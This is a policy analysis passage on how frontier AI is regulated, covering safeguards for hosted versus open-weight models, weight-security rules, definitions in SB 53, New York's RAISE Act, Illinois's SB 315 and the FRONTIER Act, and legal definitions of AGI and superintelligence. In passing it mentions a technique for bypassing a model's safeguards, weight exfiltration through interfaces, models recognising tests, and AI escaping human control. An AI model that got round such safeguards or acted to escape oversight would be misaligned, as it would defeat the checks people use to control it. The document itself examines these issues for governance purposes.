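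Logging lets a provider find misuse after it has happened. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and acknowledged that this hurt its relations with customers. A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model sends no such data to anyone. Xu, in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, counts this as an advantage for privacy and security. That is true for honest companies, but it also means that no provider has logs that would reveal misuse by a dishonest one.

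Rate limits can protect the weights themselves. The Diffusion Rule's guidelines required data centres to limit how fast information could leave through every interface connected to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the data centre had to reduce it to a narrow, carefully reviewed API. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, the limit works out as follows:

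10^12 bytes ÷ (1.58 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

A single person reading a chatbot's answers receives far less data than this, but an ordinary office internet connection can carry much more. The same guidelines required data centres to store weights on dedicated devices and to vet anyone allowed to enter unescorted. The rule excluded published models because these measures would not protect weights that were already public.

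Anthropic could patch Fable 5 because it hosted the model. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases and applied to every user as soon as the model returned, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. If the model had been downloadable, people intending to misuse it would have been the least likely to install the classifier. Similarly, SB 1047's shutdown duty covered only the copies a developer controlled.

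A government that regulates only weights therefore gives up most of these tools for hosted models, but it has a clear object to regulate and does not restrict ordinary users. Regulating access gives it more tools but affects many more people. Neither approach does much about a model whose weights are already public, so testing before release matters most for developers who plan to publish their weights.

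### What counts as a weight

Even the simpler approach needs a definition of the weights. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026 for federal oversight of the most advanced models, defines a "model weight" as a "numerical parameter" that meets three conditions:

1. It "is in a frontier model", which the bill defines as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
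2. It "is adjusted through training".
3. It "facilitates the determination of how input data for such model is transformed" into an output.

The bill uses the term "weights" mainly in its rules on security and reporting. Large developers would have to explain how they protect private weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. They would also have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, or any unauthorised access or change to them, within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had happened. The bill does not forbid publishing weights, but it lists publication as a change that may require a new risk assessment.

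A fine-tuned copy of a frontier model usually meets the definition. Its weights are still the product of training, and the bill counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so the copy does not fall below 10^26 operations. A copy fine-tuned so narrowly that it can only sort insurance claims might fail the first condition, because a foundation model has to be designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A thief might still be able to train such a copy back into a general model.

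A compressed copy is less clearly covered. The usual method, quantization, rounds each weight to save space, storing 0.7312 as 0.75, for example. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight but half a terabyte at 4 bits. Rounding is not training, so a company could argue that 0.75 was never "adjusted through training". A court would probably reject this, because the rounded number still comes from a trained one and does the same job. The Diffusion Rule's provision on foreign-made weights avoided the argument by expressly including weights changed by fine-tuning or quantization.

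Distillation also produces a smaller model, but it leaves a larger gap in the definition. The student model has new weights. If its developer used fewer than 10^26 operations, it is not a frontier model under the bill, however much it learned from one, and its parameters do not count as "model weights".

The hardest case is an adapter, the small add-on that some fine-tuning produces. Consider one layer with a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, or 100 million in all. Instead of changing each of them, a developer can train two thin grids, A and B, and add their product to the original grid W:

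new weights = W + A × B

If A is 10,000 by 16 and B is 16 by 10,000, the adapter has 320,000 numbers for this layer, about 0.3% as many as the original. These numbers seem to meet all three conditions: they are numerical parameters, training has adjusted them, and they help determine the output while the adapter is attached. But when the adapter is stored in a separate file, they are not obviously "in a frontier model".

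This would matter mainly when the original model is public, because anyone who steals the adapter can attach it to a downloaded copy. The adapter may contain everything the developer kept secret, such as the results of training on confidential research. A stolen adapter for a private model is useless without the rest of the model. Sun and colleagues' test would cover the public case more clearly because it counts adapters as part of the model. Congress could get the same result by adding the words "or is intended for use with" to the first condition.

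The definition covers only numbers, so stealing the architecture and training code without the weights would not trigger the duty to report stolen weights, even though those files could help a rival train a similar model. The Diffusion Rule's guidelines went further and required the same high level of protection for secret training techniques as for weights.

### Access for users and access for evaluators

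People who test a model often need more access than its customers get. The FRONTIER Act allows for this by defining "deploy" to exclude giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. A developer could therefore let outside testers use an unreleased model without first publishing the report the bill requires for a deployment.

The most limited form of evaluator access is the ability to send queries, which is enough to find some serious problems. The technique in Amazon's report, for example, consisted of prompts. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations spend thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards. But an evaluator who can query only the public product is testing the model and its filters together. If Fable 5 refuses to write an exploit, the evaluator can't tell from the refusal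 whether the underlying model is able to write one. A version with fewer safeguards, such as Mythos 5, is better for testing that.

An evaluator who is allowed to fine-tune a model can test how easily further training removes its refusals or improves a dangerous skill. This is especially useful before a developer publishes the weights, because users will then be able to fine-tune the model too. The developer can let evaluators fine-tune it through an API.

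Inspecting the weights lets evaluators study the calculations inside the model, for instance to look for signs that it recognises a test. It also carries the greatest risk of theft and comes closest to an export in the traditional sense. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a foreign evaluator might have needed a licence to receive weights but not to send queries. The June 2026 order removed that distinction. Under its terms, foreign nationals on the British institute's staff needed a licence even to query Fable 5, although they had helped to test its safeguards a few weeks earlier.

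An evaluator who wants to know whether a developer ignored a warning or left its weights poorly protected needs documents and interviews, because even complete access to the weights does not show how a company behaves. The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators something close to an employee's access. For a yearly audit, large developers would have to give the auditor timely access to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what they publish. The largest developers would also need a licensed "independent verification organization", which would have similar access throughout the year and report at least every six months.

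A developer could require the yearly auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and forbid copying or note-taking. Security measures for the verification organisation would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information, and the organisation's report would have to describe any material limit on what it could see. Neither provision specifies whether the evaluator may fine-tune a model or inspect its weights. Both would base access on what is "reasonably necessary", so a developer and an evaluator could still disagree about whether querying the model was enough.

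## From models to developers in American law, 2025 to July 2026

Under Biden's executive order and SB 1047, a developer had duties if its model crossed a threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science and technology office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed basing these duties on the company instead of the model. They wanted a law on the newest and most severe AI risks to cover the five to ten American firms that build the most powerful systems, and to address everything those firms do that might be dangerous.

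They call this entity-based regulation. Their sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year developing models with broad, roughly human-level abilities, or who plans to spend that much this year. American law already regulates banks largely this way, because financial products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulation starts from the product, because what a manufacturer does after shipping a drug seldom makes that drug more dangerous.

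### The case against starting with the model

Much of the argument rests on o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering and released in September 2024. It did better the more computing power it had for each answer, and a threshold for training compute does not count that power. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations.

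Training compute had also become harder to count. Developers once spent about 1% of it on the stages after pretraining, but by 2025 observers put the share at 10% to 20%. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a legislature would have to answer:

- Does the total include the computing used to generate synthetic training data?
- If a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated part count twice?
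- If a model goes on learning after its release, does running it count as training it?
- If a covered model invents a more efficient design, does the law cover a cheap new model that uses the design?

Two states could adopt the same numerical threshold but answer these questions differently, so a model could be above it in one state and below it in the other.

A law could apply to models with dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. Some dangers also do not come from the properties of any one model. A spy might steal a secret training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or a company might quietly abolish the committee that oversees its risks. A law that covers the company can deal with all of these. It also does not need to define when a modified model becomes a new one,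 because the company could report at regular intervals on whatever it is training or running.

### Small firms and harmless giants

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a spending trigger misses a small firm that builds a dangerous model. They write that if dangerous abilities spread widely, rules for the largest developers will still be necessary but may not be enough. For the remaining risks, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". They suggest a second set of rules for companies if the number of firms is manageable, and otherwise heavy spending on making infrastructure harder to attack.

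Their own evidence strengthens this objection. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 at mathematics and coding only months later. If abilities become cheap that quickly, a firm spending far less than $1 billion may soon match what only the richest firms could do before. Rules that covered only the richest firms would give the government some warning, but the firms that followed would have no duties.

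The opposite problem is a rich company whose models are harmless. The sample clause counts only work on broadly capable models, so it leaves out some of these companies, such as a carmaker that spends $2 billion on self-driving software. It would still cover a company whose general chatbot was years behind its rivals. Whether that matters depends on the duties the law imposes. A harmless company can cheaply report that it looked for dangerous abilities and found none, and the public learns something from the report. Licences and constant inspections, like those at a nuclear power plant, would cost it a great deal for little benefit. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention both kinds of duty but do not choose between them, so their answer to this objection is incomplete.

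They also describe a compromise in which the trigger depends partly or wholly on models but the duties concern the company. The American laws that followed are closer to this compromise than to the sample clause.

### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces its definitions, which build on one another:

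1. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks.
2. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure familiar from Biden's order.
3. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one.
4. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

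California's count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". If pretraining takes 9 × 10^25 operations and the later stages are 1% of the total, the total is about 9.1 × 10^25, which is below the threshold of 10^26. If the later stages are 15% of the total, the total is 9 × 10^25 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06 × 10^26, which is above it. The definition does not mention synthetic data or failed runs.

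Companies that fine-tune another company's model are a harder case. If a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and trains it a little further, the result is a frontier model, because the operations from the original run count toward the total. But California's definition of a frontier developer also requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to exceed the threshold. The start-up used very little, so it probably is not a frontier developer.

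The act's definition of an "artificial intelligence model" is also odd, because it is almost the same as the OECD's definition of an AI *system*. A regulator could perhaps argue that a product combining three models, each trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, is a single "model" trained with 1.2 × 10^26.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report serious incidents to the state. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with certain weapons, commits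 a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

The heaviest duties therefore apply only to a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has more than $500 million in revenue. This spares a rich company that has trained no such model. It also excludes any developer that either test misses, such as a large company that trained a highly capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations.

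### How New York gave up its own definitions

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California acted. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model in two ways:

- an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million; or
- a model made by "knowledge distillation" from a model of that kind, at a computing cost above $5 million.

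If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24, a twentieth of the usual threshold. The second part would therefore have covered many student models that a compute threshold misses. But the student had to be smaller than its teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities", and the teacher itself had to be above 10^26 operations, so a student of a student did not count.

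The duties fell only on a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A start-up that distilled a rival's model for $8 million would have made a frontier model but faced none of these duties. In practice, the distillation clause would mainly have covered the cheaper models that large developers distilled from their own best ones.

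Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill placed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". The March 2026 amendments, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original text and adopted California's definitions almost word for word. The amendments take effect in January 2027.

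The new wording changed who has to do what:

- A distilled model now counts only if its own training passes 10^26 operations.
- The $100 million cost test is gone, so cheaper computing will gradually bring more models above the line.
- Revenue replaced spending as the measure of a large developer. A laboratory that has spent $1 billion on training but sells almost nothing was a large developer under the first text and is not one under the second.
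- The original act barred large developers from deploying a model if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The new text relies on disclosure and on developers following their own frameworks.

The complaint about specificity is hard to apply to New York's original definition of a frontier model, which used three numbers where California's uses one. It applies much better to "unreasonable risk", a phrase New York could have clarified or dropped while keeping the clause on distillation. But copying California had a benefit, since a developer can now use the same definitions in both states.

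New York and California still impose different duties. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. New York also requires large frontier developers to file a statement of who owns them. Its penalty clause, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

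### Illinois and the yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third such state law and the first to require a yearly independent audit. The audit requirement applies to large frontier developers from January 2028. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers offer their models in all three states.

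The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are nearly the same as California's, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. But Illinois left out California's words "has used, or intends to use", so it is less clear that a start-up making small changes to a downloaded frontier model by fine-tuning it falls outside the definition of a frontier developer.

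Illinois also encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the threshold. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly included a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation.

Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have covered any model that used more than 10^26 operations *or* cost more than $100 million in computing. New York's first text, like SB 1047, required both, so cheaper computing would have removed some models above 10^26 operations from its scope, while the Illinois bill would have kept them.

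### Two federal texts

In June 2026 House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It kept the states' thresholds of 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in yearly revenue for a large frontier developer. But it added a new minimum: a developer needed more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year to count as an ordinary frontier developer.

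The minimum would spare a university or small non-profit that somehow trained a very large model, and also a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had nothing to sell yet. The draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the greatest effect on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The laboratory would then have had no duties under the federal act, and would probably have lost its duties under the state laws too.

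In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The US House of Representatives text removed the $50 million minimum for ordinary frontier developers and based the higher tiers on both revenue and spending:

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
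| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, reports on the risks of internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. The auditor checks each year whether a developer follows its own framework, while the verification organisation judges whether the framework and the developer's precautions are good enough.

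The revenue figures cover three years, so $50 million averages less than $17 million a year. This makes the federal "large" tier quite different from California's. A company with $30 million in yearly revenue and $1.5 billion of spending over three years would be large under the bill but not in California, while one with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million of spending over the same period would be large only in California. The bill also recalculates the totals every month, so a fast-growing company can change tier partway through a calendar year.

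Ball and Ramakrishnan had considered that companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below a threshold. They thought courts and regulators could handle this, as they do in banking, partly because so few firms are involved that an attempt would be obvious. The bill counts a developer's affiliates and ignores how its accountants classify the spending. However, its definition of "affiliate" mentions only control through an intermediary, while the state laws cover control "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the bill omits a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, which is probably a drafting mistake.

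The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders to frontier developers of any size, restricting the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. This power partly answers the objection about small firms, but it would cover only those whose models are above 10^26.

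### "Deploy" and "substantial modification"

A frontier developer must provide a transparency report when it deploys a new model or one with a "substantial modification". The FRONTIER Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Selling access through an API and publishing the weights both count as deployment, but using the model inside the company does not.

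New York's first text defined "deploy" more broadly, to include the developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. A company that used an unreleased model to trade shares would have needed a safety protocol first. Under the later texts, it would not need a transparency report, however powerful the model was. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use through other duties, such as the reports normally due from large developers every three months.

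The FRONTIER Act's exception for evaluators also appears in the state laws, and Illinois extends it to access given mainly for "researching" a model. The Illinois wording helps a developer that wants to share a model with a university before release, but a company might use it to argue that weights published under a research-only licence were never deployed.

The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill gives three examples: letting users fine-tune the model in a new way, releasing its weights, and adding a new feature. A company that offers a model through an API in March and publishes its weights in September may well have to submit a second report, even if the weights haven't changed. This is sensible because a developer loses so much control over a model by publishing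 its weights.

The definition is partly circular. A change counts if it requires a risk assessment, but the developer decides whether it does. To address this, the bill requires the Department of Commerce to write criteria within 180 days and large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide. The definition also covers changes in deployment but not changes in the model. If a developer retrains a model and offers it in the same way, the duty to report depends on whether the result is "new", which the bill does not define. Ball and Ramakrishnan hoped to avoid this difficulty with reports at regular intervals.

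### Three companies under the same laws

Consider three invented companies:

- A laboratory has spent $4 billion of its investors' money on AI over three years, including $2 billion last year, and earns $10 million a year. It trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $300 million, and uses it only internally, to design new materials.
- A large company earns $20 billion a year and has spent $30 billion on AI over three years. It sells access to a model that took 5 × 10^26 operations and $500 million of computing.
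- A start-up earns $5 million a year. It spent $8 million on computing to distil another company's frontier model into a smaller one with similar abilities, using about 8 × 10^24 operations.

The table shows the main duties of each once the texts are fully in force, treating each one separately.

| Text | Laboratory | Large company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Covered; duties left open | Covered; duties left open | Not covered |
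| New York's RAISE Act, first text | Safety protocol, safeguards, incident reports, no deployment at unreasonable risk | The same | None; the model is covered but the company is not |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports, and a transparency report if it releases the model | Both kinds of report, a framework, and summaries of internal risks | None |
| RAISE Act as amended | As in California | As in California, plus an ownership statement | None |
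| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus an ownership statement and a yearly audit | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | None, because its revenue is below $50 million | Both kinds of report, a framework, and licensed audits and assessments | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Incident reports, and a transparency report if it releases the model; emergency orders possible | All duties of the three tiers; emergency orders possible | None |

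The large company has the heaviest duties in every text, so the differences between audits matter more to its lawyers than the definitions do. The definitions matter a great deal to the laboratory, which has trained its model more heavily than most companies could afford. Texts that measure only spending treat it like the large company, while those that require revenue give it light duties or none. The FRONTIER Act's large tier requires both high spending and high revenue, so the laboratory, which spent $4 billion but had three-year revenue of only $30 million, falls outside it.

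Revenue has some merit as a test because it is easy to check and shows roughly who can afford lawyers and auditors, and because a company with many paying customers can do more widespread damage if its model fails. But it is a poor guide to the danger from a model that a company keeps to itself. The definition of an incident in the three states adds to this problem. If someone stole the laboratory's weights, the laboratory would have to report the theft as such only if it resulted in death or injury, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require it to report any theft.

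The start-up has no duties under any of the texts, although its model may be able to do much of what the large company's model can. New York's first text came closest to covering the start-up, because it counted the model as a frontier model. To cover the start-up, a legislature would have to restore the clause on distillation and apply some duties without a size test. A firm with $5 million in revenue might be able to afford a short transparency report and a duty to report incidents, but probably not a yearly audit. It could also have trouble finding out whether its teacher model had passed 10^26 operations.

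## General intelligence and superintelligence as legal terms, 2018 to 2026

The American frontier laws rely on numbers that a company's engineers and accountants can look up. Other texts depend on whether AI has reached general intelligence or superintelligence, neither of which has an agreed test. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Since 2018 these terms have appeared in a company charter, a contract worth billions of dollars, a petition, a Senate bill, a draft treaty and a presidential order.

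### The clause in OpenAI's contract

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not explain whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, whether manual work counts, or whether the humans are experts or average workers. These gaps do little harm in a mission statement, but OpenAI also promised in the charter to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. The charter's example of "close" was a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so the promise depended on forecasting an event the charter had only loosely defined.

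Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and much more later. According to OpenAI's published description of its structure, Microsoft's licences and commercial terms covered only technology developed before artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The clause was meant to keep investors from controlling the most powerful systems. It also let OpenAI end some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that a vague condition had been met.

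OpenAI and Microsoft later added a second test. The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems that could earn the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's early investors, about $100 billion. Wired reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's board could still declare AGI on its own under the charter's definition, but needed Microsoft's approval to declare that a system met the profit test.

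The test reportedly concerned the capability to earn the profits, so someone would still have had to forecast them, even though a sum of money looks more precise than "most economically valuable work". Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence because it depends on competition. A general system might earn much less than $100 billion if five rivals sold something similar, and a narrow product with no competitors could earn the full amount.

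In October 2025 the companies announced new terms, under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also made less depend on the answer:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
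- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032, and would now include models built after AGI.

The panel reduced the conflict of interest, since OpenAI could no longer decide the matter alone. But the announcement included no test for the panel to apply, so the meaning of AGI remained unsettled.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 regardless of technological progress, up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence until 2032 is no longer exclusive. The companies had tried for seven years to make money depend on AGI, and they now use dates and a cap instead. Two companies can renegotiate a bad definition whenever they both want to, but a legislature would have to amend a law.

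### Three ways to measure general intelligence

Testing AI on paid work is one way to make the charter's definition measurable. In 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and others compared human and AI results without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professionals in just under half of the comparisons. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.4 did so in 83%.

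If "most economically valuable work" meant more than half of such tasks, AGI had arrived by then. But GDPval covers only work done at a computer, and each task comes with instructions and the necessary files. A job also involves finding out what needs doing, dealing with colleagues and remembering earlier problems, so a high score on tasks does not show that a system can do most jobs.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), a team at Google DeepMind, proposed grades in place of a single threshold. *Levels of AGI* rates a system's performance against people and separately asks whether the system is narrow or general:

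| Level | Performance | Narrow example in 2023 | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The Go program AlphaGo | None |
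| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Superintelligence is in the bottom right cell of the table, which is for general systems at the superhuman level. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. To reach a level, it must perform at that level on most of these tasks, though it may do better on some.

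A legislature could use such grades to increase a developer's duties in steps, without deciding which grade is "real" AGI. But it would need a list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues deliberately did not supply, and a rule for how many tasks count as "most".

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) did supply a list. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human intelligence tests. It divides cognition into ten domains worth 10 points each, so a score of 100% means AGI. The team tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

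| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models are now old, so the scores are more useful for understanding the test than for judging current AI. Neither model could form lasting memories of new experiences. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide this weakness by giving models very large amounts of text to work with at once, which is expensive and does not replace real memory.

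Every domain is worth 10 points, and a court might well ask why hearing should count as much as reasoning. The choice of domains is also open to question. Psychologists grouped abilities together because people who do well on one test in a group tend to do well on the others. Machines may not follow the same pattern, so a few tests per domain could be a misleading guide to a machine's other abilities in that domain.

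### One uneven system under four definitions

AI systems are often far better than people at some things and far worse at others. A system might beat nearly every professional at mathematics and programming and do other desk work about as well as a typical professional, but forget each project when it ends. It would score 80% on the ten-domain test, with full marks in seven domains, half marks in both vision and hearing, and zero for storing memories.

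| Definition | Is it AGI? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Unclear | Whether a worker with no lasting memory can do "most" valuable work, and whether manual work counts |
| The reported profit test | Possibly | Whether it could earn about $100 billion |
| *Levels of AGI* | Perhaps, at the competent level | Whether its inability to retain new skills rules it out |
| *A Definition of AGI* | No | It falls 20 points short |

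Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score. In their example, a system that scored 90% overall but could not store memories would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. For a regulator, underestimating a system because its total is low may be a worse mistake. A system with poor vision might still program well enough to carry out serious cyberattacks. If legal duties applied only at a score of 100%, a developer could avoid them indefinitely by selling a model without a memory.

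### Whether AGI is a useful target

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should give up the goal altogether. Their paper, *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, describes six traps, several of which matter for law as well:

- People who use the same word appear to agree on a goal when they do not.
- A vague goal encourages bad science, because researchers cannot test claims of progress towards it.
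- The choice of which abilities count looks technical but depends on values and politics.
- By calling a system "general", its makers can put off deciding what it is for and whom it should serve.

They recommend setting several specific goals and having a wider group of people choose them. A legislator who followed this advice would write rules about hiring, biological weapons or the protection of model weights, without using the term AGI.

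The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor address policy directly in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025). They argue that no threshold of capability will suddenly transform the economy, because companies need years to reorganise their work around a new technology. People will recognise AGI only in retrospect if the term means a large economic effect, and reaching it may not change much by itself if the term means an ability measured in a laboratory.

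One reply is that vagueness is a reason to define the term better. Hendrycks and colleagues designed their ten-domain test to make progress measurable and disagreements specific. This answers the complaint about bad science fairly well, but it does less to answer the complaint that people want different things. Someone who worries about unemployment and someone who worries about cyberattacks need different tests, even if both call the result AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this by separating AGI from other concepts, such as AI that could replace nearly all human labour and AI that could design pandemics.

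A second reply is that some risks come from a combination of abilities. A system that could plan, write software, deceive people and keep working for months might escape human control even if each ability looked manageable alone. A law with a separate rule for each use could miss that risk. This is a good reason to regulate general systems, but it does not require a legal test for AGI. The EU regulates general-purpose models without deciding whether any of them matches a human.

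The term "AGI" does less harm in a law that only orders a study. Congress's defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a committee on future AI, including AGI. If the committee misjudges where AGI begins, it may write a poor report, but no company would be fined as a result.

### Superintelligence in a petition and a bill

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which its introduction describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition should stay until there is

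1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and
2. "strong public buy-in".

This was a petition, so it did not need the precision of a statute. A legislature enacting it would have to decide who measures the consensus, how broad it must be, and whether a poll or a vote shows public support. The first condition is also difficult in practice, because scientists would have to agree that a system is safe before anyone may build it. They could study weaker systems and the theory of controlling stronger ones, but they might never agree on how far those results apply.

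A few weeks earlier, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under the bill, an AI is an "artificial superintelligence" if it has all of the following characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
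- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially change or improve itself in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

The second characteristic is much less demanding than the petition's description. Morris and colleagues would call a system that matches people at most tasks competent AGI, three levels below superintelligence. A system could therefore be a superintelligence under the bill while being much less capable than the systems the petition's signatories wanted to prohibit. The third characteristic is hard to test because it combines "potentially", "could" and "plausibly". An evaluator could rarely prove that a capable programming system lacked it.

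The imagined system with no lasting memory might lack the first characteristic because it could not stay with a task for long, but it would still count if its developer could easily add a memory. The wording on easy modification closes the loophole that a 100% threshold on the ten-domain test would leave open.

The bill relies little on this definition. A developer's main duty is to submit any system trained with more than 10^26 operations to an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy before deploying it. The contested term "superintelligence" affects what the department studies and a plan it must send to Congress, with options for preventing or managing superintelligence that could include nationalisation.

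### Limits on computing and research

When a law aims to stop anyone from building a system, defining the system by its abilities is a weakness because, as Anderljung and colleagues noted, nobody can test the system until it exists. If the people who fear superintelligence are right, testing it then may be too late. Officials could test a model at intervals during training, or forbid an earlier ability that seems likely to lead to superintelligence, but both approaches depend on predicting which abilities come next.

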